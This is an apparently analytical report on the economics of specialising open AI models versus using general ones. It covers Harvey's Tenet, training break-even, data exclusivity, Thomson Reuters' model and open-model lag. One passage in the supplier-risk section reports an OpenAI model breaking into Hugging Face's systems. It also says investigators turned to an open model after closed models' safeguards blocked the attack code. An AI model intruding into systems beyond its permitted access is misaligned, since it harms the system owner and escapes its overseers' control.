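| Kimi K3 | $4.14 | 12.92% | $32 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | $10.55 | 27.08% | $39 |
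| GPT-6.2 Astra | $7.33 | 16.25% | $45 |
| Muse Spark Open | $13.63 | 25.00% | $55 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $19.37 | 5.00% | $387 |

Argon costs more per attempt than GPT-6.2 Astra but less per passed task. The ranking of K3, Argon and Astra by cost per passed task is uncertain because the test has only 120 tasks. Moving each pass rate up or down by one standard error gives $26 to $42 per passed task for K3, $34 to $46 for Argon and $37 to $57 for Astra.

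Muse Ember's lead is far too large to be chance. It used more tokens than K3, but they cost only about 1.2 cents per million. Hy4 Flash and MiMo V2.6 Flash have similar prices, at about 1 cent per million. MiMo V2.6 Flash passed 13.33% of tasks, about the same as K3, for 9 cents each. Anyone who specialises a large open model to save money may find that a small general model is already cheaper.

### Adding the person who checks the work

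Dividing by the pass rate assumes that the company can spot a failed attempt for free and that another attempt may well succeed. Neither assumption is realistic for legal work, because a lawyer has to read the document to know whether it is right, and a model that misses a buried clause once may miss it every time.

Failed documents are also often nearly right. Argon met 96.3% of the criteria on average, so a lawyer would usually repair its draft instead of asking for a new one. If a person checks every document and repairs the failures, every task gets finished and the formula becomes:

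cost per finished task = model's cost + cost of checking + (1 − pass rate) × cost of a repair

Suppose a lawyer's time costs the firm $100 an hour, checking a document takes one hour and repairing a failed one takes two more.

| Model | Model's cost | Checking | Average repair | Cost per finished task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muse Ember | $0.12 | $100 | $150 | $250 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | $10.55 | $100 | $146 | $256 |
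| GPT-6.2 Astra | $7.33 | $100 | $168 | $275 |
| Kimi K3 | $4.14 | $100 | $174 | $278 |

K3 goes from second cheapest to most expensive, and the model bill is at most 4% of the total cost. Argon costs $6.41 more per attempt than K3, but its failure rate is 14 percentage points lower, so it is cheaper overall when a repair costs more than about $45, or 27 minutes of the lawyer's time. Compared with Ember, Argon is worth its higher price only if a repair costs more than about $500.

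The formula wrongly treats all failures as equally expensive. On Artificial Analysis's version of the benchmark, Muse Wonder averaged 0.89 serious hallucinations per task and GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 0.06. Before counting these, Wonder's finished task costs $260, $15 less than Astra's. If each hallucination takes an extra half-hour to find and remove, Wonder's cost rises to $304 and Astra's to $278. The two boards use different software, so this is only a rough illustration. Ember isn't in Artificial Analysis's top 15, so its true cost to a law firm could be much higher than $250.

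Harvey says that training improved Tenet while "keeping cost stable". If Tenet costs the same $4.14 as K3 and passes 21.8% of tasks, as estimated earlier, each finished task would cost about $261. That is $18 less than with K3, all of it saved on lawyers' time. Argon would still be $4 cheaper than Tenet, but the estimate is so uncertain that the two are about level.

### When training pays for itself

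A company that trains its own model pays a large sum at the beginning and hopes to recover it a little at a time:

tasks needed to break even = training cost ÷ saving per task

Harvey hasn't published what Tenet cost. Its training used about 216,000 hours on Nvidia B300 chips, counting two months as 60 days, and the price of an hour varies widely. Computedesk's *What does a B300 cost?* puts actual deals in April at about $4.03. Narahari's *B300 Rental Cost in 2026* (2026) gives a market median of $8.31 in August, around the time Harvey finished. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) put a B300 at $10.85 on 28 November. Oracle charges $18, the highest price among the cloud companies in Cyfuture Cloud's *Rent NVIDIA B300 GPU*.

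| Price per chip-hour | Source | Cost of 216,000 hours |
|---|---|---|
| $4.03 | computedesk, April | $0.9 million |
| $8.31 | Narahari, August | $1.8 million |
| $10.85 | EconoTimes, November | $2.3 million |
| $18.00 | Cyfuture Cloud, Oracle's price | $3.9 million |

The other costs are guesses. Harvey describes six months of research. If ten people worked on Tenet for that long, at $500,000 a year each including overheads, they cost $2.5 million. If the 1,750 practice tasks cost an average of $1,000 each in expert time, they add $1.75 million. Computing at November's price brings the total to about $6.6 million and makes up roughly a third of it. The total could be higher if Harvey's 60 days don't include failed experiments.

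The saving depends on who is counting. The law firm pays for the lawyer's time and Harvey pays for the model, so Harvey recovers only the difference in model bills unless it can charge more for better work. TMTPost's *全球估值最高的法律AI独角兽Harvey，基于Kimi K3推出自有模型Tenet* says that more than 200,000 lawyers use Harvey. If each ran one long task a month, and Tenet cost $4.14 a task, the break-even points would be:

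| General model that Tenet replaces | Its cost per task | Saving per task | Tasks to recover $6.6 million | Months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $25.46 | $21.32 | 0.3 million | 1.5 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | $10.55 | $6.41 | 1.0 million | 5 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | $7.33 | $3.19 | 2.1 million | 10 |

Harvey was using GPT-6 Astra in September. In November, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, which used half as many tokens, cost 71% less per task and passed more than twice as many tasks. A project that would have paid for itself in six weeks now takes ten months to do so.

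These calculations assume that Tenet stays useful long enough for Harvey to recover its cost. If Harvey has to retrain every six months at the same price, it spends $1.1 million a month, so at 200,000 tasks a month it needs to save $5.50 on each. Replacing Argon would save that much, but replacing GPT-6.2 Astra wouldn't. Reusing all the practice tasks would lower the required saving to about $4, which is still more than replacing GPT-6.2 Astra would save.

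### If a general model halves its price

Training a specialised model pays off through the difference between its cost per task and a competing model's, so a cut in the competitor's price reduces the saving by a larger proportion. If Argon's cost fell by half, to $5.28 a task, Tenet's saving would shrink from $6.41 to $1.14 a task and the break-even point would move from 5 months to 29. If GPT-6.2 Astra's cost fell by half, it would be cheaper than Tenet, and Harvey would never recover the training cost from lower bills.

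More generally, suppose the specialised model costs a fraction x of what the general one costs. Halving the general model's price then multiplies the break-even time by:

(1 − x) ÷ (0.5 − x)

At x = 0.05, the figure for the insurer's small form-reading model, the wait to break even roughly doubles. At x = 0.39, the figure for Tenet and Argon, it grows more than fivefold. At 0.5 or above, the company never breaks even. A small model that is 20 times cheaper than its rival is therefore much safer from price cuts than a large one that is 2.5 times cheaper.

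Maintenance costs can wipe out the savings from even a small model. The insurer saved $8,550 a month by moving its reading to one. If the model cost $50,000 to build, mostly in staff time, it would pay for itself in about six months, or in a year if the general model's price halved. But if an engineer on $200,000 a year spent a quarter of their time maintaining it, that would add about $4,170 a month. The model would then take nearly a year to pay for itself at the old price. After the price cut, it would save only $4,050 a month before maintenance, so the insurer would lose money for as long as it kept the model.

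Prices for general models can rise as well as fall. On 24 September 2026, OpenAI's list price per million output tokens was $60 for o1, $8 for the later o3 and $30 for GPT-5.5, the newest of the three, according to *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (2026). But competition can bring prices down quickly. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026) finds that reasoning models went from 83 times the price of other models to about half that price within two quarters, largely because the Chinese company DeepSeek released its open model R1. Anyone planning to specialise a model should probably check whether the sums still work if general-model prices halve at least once during the specialised model's life.

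### Running the model

The $4.14 for K3 is the price per task through an endpoint, a web address where a provider receives requests and charges for each token. A company that runs the model on its own machines also pays for the hours when they are idle.

If the insurer ran its small model on one H100, an older Nvidia chip that EconoTimes priced at $2.95 an hour, the chip would cost about $2,120 over a 30-day month. That is almost five times the $450 the insurer pays for 900 million tokens at 50 cents per million. The chip would be cheaper only if the insurer needed more than about 4.2 billion tokens a month and one chip could process them all.

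The same calculation for a model the size of K3 starts at a much higher cost. Computedesk says a mixture-of-experts model with a trillion parameters fits on four B300s, so K3, with 2.8 trillion, would need about a dozen. At November's price, they cost about $94,000 a month, the same as 22,600 tasks through an endpoint. Breaking even would take 31 tasks an hour around the clock. Lawyers who work ten hours a day on 22 days a month would have to send about 100 tasks an hour, and the machines would be idle for more than two-thirds of the time.

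Hosts lower the cost of each request by processing many requests together in a batch. To produce a token, a chip has to read the model's weights from memory, which takes about as long for dozens of requests as for one, so each request in a batch uses less of the chip's time. A model with only one company's traffic rarely fills a batch.

LoRA adapters avoid this by letting specialised models share a base model and its batches. *EdgeLoRA* (Shen, He et al., 2025) describes two ways of running them. The software can merge an adapter into the base model's weights, which adds no delay, but the machine then serves only that specialism until the software swaps in another adapter. Or it can leave the base model unchanged and calculate each adapter's contribution separately, so that the base model can process requests for different specialisms together.

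With the second method, Shen and colleagues' system handled two to four times as many requests as standard software that could run only one adapter at a time. They used small models on devices such as the Raspberry Pi, so the gain may be different in data centres. Earlier systems such as Punica and S-LoRA do share a base model in similar ways on servers, though. If the insurer had ten specialised models, each busy 5% of the time, giving each its own H100 would cost about $21,000 a month. A single H100 with ten adapters would cost about a tenth of that and still be idle half the time.

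Sharing works less well for adapters as large as Tenet's, which has about 105 billion parameters. Ten law firms' adapters of that size would together be more than a third of the size of the base model, and a host would have to keep them in memory or load them when a request arrived. Harvey's plan to let firms own their models would probably need smaller adapters, or firms willing to pay for the space.

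In *Open-weight AI models are getting cheaper and better*, Falconer (2026), an executive at the data software company Confluent, advises most companies to use a hosting firm, and to run their own machines only if AI is central to their business and they have the scale and the experts. The figures above support this advice.

Running a model in-house may also be getting harder to justify. CFi.CN's *AI核心指标尚未亮红灯 GPU租赁需求韧性超预期* (2026) reports that the hourly price of renting a B200, a slightly older chip than the B300, rose from $6.38 to $8.92 in three months while token prices fell, so a company has to use rented chips more to break even. It also says cloud companies recover what they pay for a chip in about nine months, so a company that could keep its machines busy for years might do better to buy them. But The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates*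 described a sudden oversupply of servers at the end of November. A few days later, its *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need* reported brokers' accounts of AI startups that had committed to more servers than they could use.

### Harvey's margins

The best-known evidence that a specialised open model saves money comes from Harvey's accounts, and it is weak. Harvey's gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct costs of providing its product, fell from about 50% at the start of 2026 to minus 50% by June, according to a Bloomberg report that Constantin summarises. Its direct costs rose from about $50 to $150 for every $100 it earned. Bloomberg's source was an unnamed person familiar with the matter, and Harvey declined to comment on its finances.

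Customers used Harvey much more after it updated its AI agents in March. The company says its token use rose twentyfold this year, and OpenAI and Anthropic now charge businesses for usage on top of subscriptions. At Harvey's annual revenue of about $350 million, a margin of minus 50% means losing nearly $15 million a month. Harvey had good reason to try training a model, since even a $6.6 million project would cost less than two weeks of losses at that rate.

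People familiar with the work told Bloomberg that the margin turned positive after Harvey launched Tenet and made "other changes" to how it uses AI. Harvey launched Tenet only as a research preview, and Anthropic told investors that Harvey still needs its Opus model for the hardest tasks. Constantin's claim that Harvey "stopped renting" therefore overstates what is known.

The other changes could have included moving simple work to cheaper general models, cutting the number of tokens each agent uses, and limiting heavy users or charging them more. Harvey's cheaper model for document tables may have helped too. Nobody outside Harvey knows how much each of these contributed. Harvey announced Tenet in August and Bloomberg published its report on 21 September, so there had been only a few weeks of results.

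Harvey's costs had to fall by a third for its margin to go from minus 50% to zero on the same revenue. Replacing GPT-6 Astra with a model that costs as much as K3 saves 84% per task. If model fees were Harvey's only direct cost, it would have had to move roughly 40% of its spending to the cheaper model, which is possible but a lot for a model still in preview.

Tenet costs about as much per task as its base model, Kimi K3, so plain K3 would have produced about the same saving. Even if moving to an open model explains the recovery, the specialised training may have added little to it, unless it made the model good enough for work that K3 couldn't do. Companies also usually count the cost of developing a model as research, which gross margin leaves out, so Harvey's margin could look healthy before Tenet had earned back any of its training cost.

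## Who holds the data that matters

Any competitor can download Kimi K3, so a company that trains it further can keep its lead only if it has something competitors lack. Supporters of specialised models usually say this is data, but the large laboratories can fairly easily buy or copy some of the kinds of data these models use.

### Four kinds of data

Specialists have no exclusive claim to court decisions, statutes, medical papers and other text on the open web, though they may organise it better. In October 2025 Vals AI (2025) published a comparison of legal research products with ChatGPT. It concluded that access to proprietary databases set the legal products apart, even when the databases consisted mainly of public material, but that the gap might close as general tools got better at long searches. Legal IT Insider's *Vals AI’s benchmarking report for legal research is out* reports that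 Counsel Stack, one of the legal products, scored highest by a narrow margin and that ChatGPT did almost as well, but notes that the market leaders didn't take part.

General laboratories can rarely train on a firm's contracts, memos and client files, or on a publisher's archive, but their customers can let a model read them. OpenAI launched Astra for Law with 26 partner companies' plugins, which connect ChatGPT to software that law firms already use. OpenAI's engineers have also built tools inside individual firms. Riley describes one at Sullivan & Cromwell that uses the firm's negotiating playbooks and selected precedents to review a new deal and propose changes to the contract.

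Records of corrections show what users accepted, edited or rejected. Whoever runs the product collects them, so Cursor has them for code and Intercom has them for customer service. The laboratories also collect them from their own products. *Thomson*, a report by Chen, Parker and colleagues on the model that Thomson Reuters trained, says that OpenAI and Anthropic probably hold more of these records on general questions than anyone else. They are likely to know less about specialised work done in other companies' software. A laboratory whose model drafts a contract inside Harvey may see the request and the draft, but not the lawyer's later changes.

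Reinforcement learning uses practice environments with expert graders to reward good work, and these environments exist only because somebody pays for them. Mercor and others helped Harvey with the environments for Tenet. Harvey also worked on a set of hard research problems with Snorkel AI, which it calls a leader in creating expert data for frontier AI. Suppliers like these will sell to a large laboratory as readily as to Harvey.

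| Kind of data | Who holds it | How a general laboratory can get it |
|---|---|---|
| Public text | Anyone | Collect it and build a good index |
| A firm's documents | The firm, often on a client's behalf | Read them when a customer connects them |
| Records of corrections | Whoever runs the product | Use its own products' records, or get customers' permission |
| Practice environments | Whoever pays for them | Buy them from the specialists' suppliers |

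Only the documents and the correction records are hard for an outsider to get. Harvey trained Tenet without its customers' documents or correction records, so Tenet's gains are not evidence that private data gives a specialist an advantage.

### Permission to train

A law firm that holds a client's documents isn't necessarily free to train a model on them, because it owes the client confidentiality. Suppliers to law firms have mostly responded by promising not to train on customers' data, which is the most exclusive data in law. Harvey has promised this for all its specialised models, and Thomson Reuters has for its own. OpenAI offers eligible law firms zero data retention when they use Astra for Law through its API, and by default it excludes their ChatGPT Enterprise use from human review. Cursor, by contrast, trained on its users' sessions, which suggests that permission to use data matters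 at least as much as holding it.

Confidentiality also applies inside a firm. An ethical wall keeps lawyers who act for one client away from the files of another, usually because the clients' interests conflict. A search tool can check a lawyer's permissions before it returns a document, but a model trained on every file in the firm has no equivalent check, because everyone uses the same weights. Thomson Reuters, which sells its own legal AI, warns that general-purpose memory features have no ethical walls either. Harvey limits its memory feature to one user's preferences, and is building a shared version that ties information to the right client or project. The law firm Latham & Watkins is working with OpenAI on the same problem.

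A firm could train a separate LoRA adapter on each client's files. But then no adapter could answer a question about precedents across all the firm's clients, which is one of the main reasons to train on the archive.

OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms also restrict customers from using the models' outputs to build competing models. The answers a general model has already given are one of the cheapest sources of training data. Belcak and colleagues' procedure for replacing a large model starts by recording its answers and may end by training a small model to imitate them. It's debatable whether a model that only sorts an insurer's claims competes with OpenAI. Harvey would have a harder time arguing that a legal model it sells to law firms doesn't compete with OpenAI.

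A company can avoid the problem by training on answers its own staff wrote, or on the output of an open model whose licence allows it. Chen and colleagues say they checked the licences for all their training data and AI use, and did no large-scale distillation. Another reason they avoided it is that a model trained to imitate another can rarely surpass it.

### Learning an archive or searching it

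A firm that is allowed to use its files still has to decide whether to train a model on them or let a general model search them. Harvey tested this with Engram, a startup that trains models on organisations' own knowledge. They used an invented law firm, which has no real clients to protect.

*LAB* (Pereyra and Grupen, 2026) describes the firm, Calderwood & Harkness, which has 46 clients, 266 matters (pieces of work for a client) and 9,288 files totalling 108 million tokens. Each matter began as a specification of about 1,000 tokens that listed facts such as a two-year non-compete clause or a lawsuit that ended in a settlement. Software then wrote 10 to 200 documents expressing those facts. Because the builders knew where they had put each fact, they could calculate the right answers to 250 tasks, such as finding every earlier deal with a certain term.

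When GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 had to search the files from scratch, they took five minutes or more per task and met only about half of the grading criteria. They mostly reasoned correctly about what they found, but stopped looking too early. Neither model completed any of the tasks that required the most separate points.

Engram then trained Qwen3.8-27B, an open model, on the archive:

1. The model explored the firm's files.
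2. It condensed what it found into about a million tokens of structured notes.
3. It learned the contents through distillation and reinforcement learning, using practice material it had generated itself.

Harvey reports that this raised the share of criteria met by more than 15% and the share of tasks completed by nearly 10%. It also cut tokens on completed tasks by 58% and cost per query by 90%. Giving the model more time to study improved its answers and reduced the tokens it needed for each one, while giving Opus 4.8 more time to reason used more tokens and improved its answers less.

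The saving is large enough that it probably holds for real archives too, at least for firms that ask a lot of questions. Suppose a query costs $1 with a general model and 10 cents with the trained one, and training on the archive costs $20,000. The firm then recovers the training cost after about 22,000 queries, provided the archive doesn't change enough to require retraining first.

The gain in quality is harder to interpret. All the facts in the specifications come to about 266,000 tokens, so the answers to every question could fit in roughly a quarter of the model's notes. A real firm has no such list of the facts in its archive, and its lawyers will ask about things that nobody thought to write down. The experiment also changed the notes and the weights at the same time. The general models had no notes, though they could have used them, and Pereyra and Grupen themselves recommend preparing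 indexes and summaries in advance.

Engram's *Learning in a world of notes* (2026) separates the two better. Engram gave models a fixed set of good notes and a carefully written prompt, then trained them with reinforcement learning. Accuracy rose by 7 to 20 percentage points, and the trained models beat frontier models that had the same notes. The models had learned which notes to read and when to check the original documents. Engram ran these tests itself and sells this kind of training.

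The gains lasted when the notes changed, so the model had probably learned more about how to use notes than about what was in them. That helps a firm whose information changes every week, but it weakens the argument about exclusive data, because a general laboratory could teach its own models the same skill on invented archives like Calderwood & Harkness, which Harvey has published.

It also fits uneasily with Engram's own pitch. In Sequoia Capital's podcast episode *Memory and Continual Learning*, Engram's founders argue for building a team's knowledge into a model's weights, so that it knows the company the way an employee of several years would. Such an employee would also know when the rules had changed. Thomson Reuters gives the example of a system that remembers a legal position from six months ago and applies it after a court has overruled the case behind it. A model that relied on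 its weights would keep making this mistake until it was retrained, unless it checked a current source.

An academic method called Cartridges, which Engram builds on, may offer a compromise. According to AI Engineer's *Enterprise AI memory and agent infrastructure*, the method trains a compact, reusable memory for a collection of documents, so the model does not have to process the whole collection for each question. In principle, a firm could keep one such memory for each client and load only those that a given lawyer is allowed to see.

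### Astra for Law: a general model with a better index

OpenAI chose retrieval for Astra for Law. Its index covers US case law, statutes, regulations, court rules and administrative decisions across more than 230 million web addresses, and OpenAI adds sources daily. The case law comes from CourtListener, a database run by the nonprofit Free Law Project.

Riley reports OpenAI's results on 200 questions from Vals AI's Legal Research Bench, which tests whether a model finds the right legal authority and the right passage in it. Astra for Law answered 54.0% correctly, compared with 38.7% for GPT-6 Astra with web search alone, both at their highest reasoning effort. The 15.3-point gap is about three times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. Astra for Law also found 24% more of the relevant cases on case-law questions.

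The instructions for legal analysis may account for some of the gain, since OpenAI added them along with the index. But the result doesn't depend on exclusive data, because the material was public and OpenAI did better mainly by organising it. OpenAI changed the weights for Harvey's custom model in 2024, but not for its own product two years later.

Astra for Law still failed 46% of the questions, which leaves room for a specialist. OpenAI's lead over other suppliers of legal tools may not last, because anyone can build on CourtListener. But OpenAI can reach many customers quickly. It launched the product to selected firms in September, and by mid-November any ChatGPT Enterprise customer could request access, according to OpenAI's *Astra for Law leads in legal intelligence* (2026).

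These results can't be compared directly with Engram's, because one test concerns public law and the other a single firm's files. Together they suggest that studying an archive in advance makes sense when many people keep asking about the same files, and that an index makes more sense for law that changes daily.

### Thomson: a content owner trains its own model

If exclusive content gives a specialist a lasting advantage, Thomson Reuters should have one. It owns Westlaw, one of the main legal databases, as well as Practical Law, the tax service Checkpoint and the Reuters news archive. In July 2026 it announced a model called Thomson, which it made from the open model Qwen3.5-397B.

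The team started from more than 19 trillion tokens of public and proprietary text and kept 200 billion. About a third was proprietary documents, a third was synthetic text written from those documents, and a third was general material to preserve the model's other skills. The first stage of training still damaged those skills, so the team averaged the new weights with the old ones, which recovered most of the loss. It then trained the model on pairs of better and worse answers, and finally with reinforcement learning. The last full run cost less than $450,000, but Chen and colleagues estimate that the whole development cost about $40 million, which few law firms would spend.

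They then tested Thomson against general models under the same conditions. The scores are averages over several tests in each field, except journalism, which had only one.

| Field | Qwen3.5 (base) | Thomson | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 73.3 | 78.4 | 78.1 | 76.1 | 78.3 |
| Tax | 81.9 | 85.1 | 84.6 | 86.7 | 86.3 |
| Journalism | 77.2 | 80.9 | 79.0 | 84.5 | 82.3 |

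Training improved the base model by three to five points in law, tax and journalism. But in law, Thomson led Opus 4.8 by only 0.1 points and GLM-5.2, an open general model, by 0.3. In tax and journalism, where Thomson Reuters also owns a lot of content, Kimi K3 and Opus 4.8 were ahead. The content helped Thomson catch up with the summer's best general models but not clearly pass them.

The public announcement, *Thomson Reuters Built Its Own AI Model* (Hron and Schwarz, 2026), is more flattering. It places Thomson ahead of GPT-5.5, but according to its notes, GPT-5.5 ran without reasoning while Thomson used "test-time scaling", meaning extra computing on each answer. In the technical report, one such method, merging several attempts into one answer, raised Thomson's scores by 1.4 to 8.8 points.

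Thomson did much better when it could search Thomson Reuters' databases. In a blind study, 35 attorney editors wrote 3,035 requests like those they would make at work and compared pairs of answers. Thomson could search legal databases and Reuters news, while the five competing models, from OpenAI and Anthropic, could search the web. On legal requests, the editors preferred Thomson in 54% to 64% of comparisons, depending on the competitor, and the competitor in 26% to 33%. They rated the answers about equally sound in law, but found Thomson's more complete and useful.

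Chen and colleagues also compared the full system with reduced versions of itself. On legal requests, the editors preferred the full system to one with only news search by 57% to 24%, but split 41% to 40% between the full system and the model with no tools. The first result suggests that the legal databases matter a lot, but if they were the reason for Thomson's success, removing every tool should have hurt at least as much as leaving only news search.

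One explanation is that a model with only a news search relies too much on news articles to answer legal questions, while a model with no tools uses the law it learned in training. If so, the weights hold a good deal of useful law. Another is that the editors rewarded answers that looked complete without checking every citation. The full system also had more detailed instructions, so the tools weren't the only difference. The study didn't test the untrained Qwen model with the same databases, so its results don't separate the value of training on the content from the value of searching it.

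Hron and Schwarz say Thomson has used less than 10% of its content so far, which leaves plenty of room for improvement. That may be too optimistic. The team started with what it considered the best material, so the rest is probably less useful.

Thomson Reuters doesn't seem to be relying on its own model, Thomson, alone. It first used Thomson for Tabular Analysis, a tool for reviewing many documents at once, much like Harvey's Review Table. It is also bringing information from its HighQ software into ChatGPT and previewing a ChatGPT connector for CoCounsel, its legal assistant. Anthropic also has partnerships with Thomson Reuters, according to Legal IT Insider's *OpenAI launches legal vertical with hire of Ironclad co-founder*. A content owner can therefore make money from exclusive data whichever model uses it, which is good for Thomson Reuters but doesn't make a specialised model necessary.

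### What would show that exclusive data decides the matter

Thomson Reuters could run the most informative test, because it has the content, the training system and the experts. It would train the same base model twice on the same budget, once with its exclusive content and once with an equal amount of public legal text. Both models and the best current general model would get identical access to Westlaw. Practising lawyers would write new questions, compare the answers without knowing which model wrote them, and check the citations.

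- If the model trained on exclusive content beat both of the others, and still beat the next general model six months later without retraining, exclusive data in the weights would be giving a lasting advantage.
- If the general model did as well once it could search Westlaw, the content would be valuable but specialised weights wouldn't be.
- If the model trained on public text did as well, the training would matter and the exclusive content wouldn't.

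This wouldn't need a huge study. Chen and colleagues had about 400 legal comparisons for each competing model, just about enough to detect a 10-point difference between wins and losses.

Correction records need a separate test, which Intercom could run more cheaply. It could train one version of Fin Apex on its customers' real conversations and another on conversations written by experts, then send each version a random share of the traffic. If only the version trained on real conversations resolved more issues than the newest general models, and kept doing so through two or three new releases of those models, that would be much better evidence that exclusive data matters than anything published about law so far.

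## The risks of depending on open or closed suppliers

Intercom and Thomson Reuters own data that nobody else has, but each started from a model that someone else made. A company that uses a closed model depends on the owner to keep selling access on tolerable terms, while one that further trains an open model can keep its copy for good but depends on others to keep publishing better ones.

### When a closed supplier changes the terms

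The routine risks are that a supplier raises its prices or retires a model. Usage charges helped push Harvey's gross margin below zero this year. OpenAI's fine-tuning customers will lose their tuned models when OpenAI retires the base models. A customer using a general model without fine-tuning can move its prompts to the replacement and retest them, but a customer with a tuned model also loses the training.

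Suppliers of open models raise prices too. DeepSeek multiplied its output prices by 2.3 to 4.6 on 16 August 2026, which Mozilla records as the first rise in an open model's list price. But its customers could move to another host.

A supplier can also stop selling to a customer. In June 2025 Anthropic cut off most of the direct access that Windsurf, a maker of coding software, had to its Claude models. Windsurf complained that it had less than five days' notice. News outlets were reporting that OpenAI was about to buy Windsurf, and Jared Kaplan, one of Anthropic's founders, said it would be odd for Anthropic to be selling Claude to OpenAI. He added that Anthropic was short of computing power. According to Constantin, Arthur Mensch of Mistral gives a less flattering account, stressing that Anthropic was building its own coding agent, Claude Code, at the time. OpenAI's purchase fell through,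 and Windsurf regained access to Claude after another company, Cognition, bought it. The restored access fits Kaplan's explanation better than Mensch's, since Cognition also competes with Claude Code.

Something similar happened with Cursor. SpaceX agreed in June 2026 to buy the company for $60 billion in shares, as Shah and Kalia reported for Reuters. The deal closed on 14 August, according to Channel Insider's *OpenAI to Cut Cursor Off From Its Models After SpaceX Acquisition* (2026). On 28 August OpenAI told SpaceX it would wind down its contract with Cursor and proposed 12 November as the last day.

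OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026) explains why OpenAI cancelled its contract with Cursor. SpaceX now owns Twitter, which OpenAI says broke its contract after Elon Musk bought it, and xAI, which Musk admitted under oath had violated OpenAI's terms of service. OpenAI therefore couldn't be confident that SpaceX would keep to its terms. Cursor's contract let OpenAI cancel only within a limited time after a change of owner, and OpenAI says it gave the longest notice the contract allows, which was 76 days. During the notice period, Cursor would get no newer models, starting with Astra.

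Cursor's chief executive said OpenAI's models made up roughly 5% of users' traffic, according to Inzonex's *OpenAI cuts off Cursor after the SpaceX acquisition*. If so, the loss was small, because Cursor already offered models from several other suppliers. IDC's *OpenAI’s Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026) treats the cutoff as a competitive move that strengthens OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, but notes that developers could still connect Cursor to OpenAI through their own accounts. That may be why Cursor's tool still had temporary access to OpenAI's models when SpaceX renamed it on 30 November.

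European law does little for customers whose supplier cuts them off. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI to stop supplying models to Cursor after SpaceX acquisition* (2026), the EU's cloud switching rules protect only customers who leave a provider themselves.

Windsurf and Cursor both sold coding tools that competed with their supplier's, and a rival of that supplier had bought each company or was expected to. An insurer is in neither position, so these cases are weak evidence that it needs its own model. Harvey is at greater risk of being cut off, since OpenAI now sells Astra for Law. But Harvey already uses three laboratories' models, and adding a second supplier costs much less than training a model for two months on 150 chips.

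A closed supplier can also refuse particular work without dropping the customer. In July 2026 Hugging Face was investigating a break-in to its systems by an OpenAI model. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026), it first tried frontier models from other companies' services, but their safeguards couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker and blocked the attack code it needed the models to read. Hugging Face used Z.ai's open GLM 5.2 instead. Having several closed suppliers didn't help, because they all applied much the same rule. A fraud investigator or a toxicologist could run into this problem sooner than a company that processes refunds.

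### How far behind the open bases are

A company that trains an open model starts as far behind the best closed model as its base model is. Published estimates of that gap range from about three months to 18 months.

Most estimates of how far open models trail closed ones take an open model's score on an index, find the first closed model that scored at least as high, and count the days between them. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) does this with Artificial Analysis's Progress Index, which puts models from different years on one scale. On 3 December the best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337, a level Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, scored 323, which put it 177 days behind.

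Epoch AI's index, which combines many benchmarks, shows open models trailing closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. For example, Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 in April, five months after Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 153.5. Any single comparison is rough, because Epoch's margin of error for K2.6 is 11 points wide and the average gap between open and closed models is only 8 points. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that the gap had widened slightly since October 2025.

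Mozilla starts from the length of task that a model completes about half the time, as measured by METR, a research group that tests AI systems. The longest tasks for closed models are 1.74 times as long as those for open ones, and the closed figure doubles every 5.5 months. So:

lag = 5.5 months × log₂(1.74) ≈ 4.4 months

Mozilla also finds that the open figure doubles faster, every 3.9 months. If both trends continued, open models would catch up in about 11 months. Forecasts of this kind have a poor record, so there is good reason to distrust the trends. In a post headed *Prediction*, Jamie Dborin of the AI company Doubleword forecast that an open model would reach the frontier on 3 December 2026. On that day, Raschka found that the frontier was 93 days away.

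SemiAnalysis divides the history into three eras and uses different tests for each, because old tests stop distinguishing between strong models. It measures how long open models took to match the leading closed model from the start of the era. In the reasoning era, which began in September 2024, they took 8.5 months. In the current agent era, they took 4.8 months to match Claude Opus 4.5 and six months to match GPT-5.2. SemiAnalysis describes the time as halving with each era, but this overstates the drop to six months, which is about 70% of 8.5.

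Nathan Lambert's estimates of how far open models lag have the widest range. In February he called the gap steady at about six months and expected it to be six to nine. In March he wrote on Interconnects that open models had always been 6 to 18 months behind, which was a judgement about their whole history, not a measurement. By July his estimate had fallen to three to five months.

Two further estimates suggest that the gap depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?* uses 17 benchmarks and finds a lag of four to six months on public ones, but eight to ten on those with private questions. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* uses Epoch's data and finds that the best open model, GLM-5.3, is much further behind on hacking and computer security than on general ability.

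| Estimate | When | Lag in months | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interconnects | March 2026 | 6–18 | Judgement of the whole history |
| Epoch AI | Mid-2026 | 4 | Average on an index of many benchmarks |
| SemiAnalysis | August 2026 | 4.8–6 | Time taken to match early closed models of the agent era |
| Mozilla | September 2026 | 4.4 | Length of task completed half the time |
| Barry | October 2026 | 6–7 | Hacking and security tests |
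| Raschka | December 2026 | 3 (best open model), 6 (best American one) | Days since a closed model reached the same score |
| *How far behind are open models?* | 2026 | 4–6 (public tests), 8–10 (private tests) | 17 benchmarks |

Estimates of the lag differ partly because they are measured on different dates. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November, and the lag has grown by a day every day since. It will fall again when somebody publishes a better open model. An average over a year includes periods when the lag is long as well as periods when it is short.

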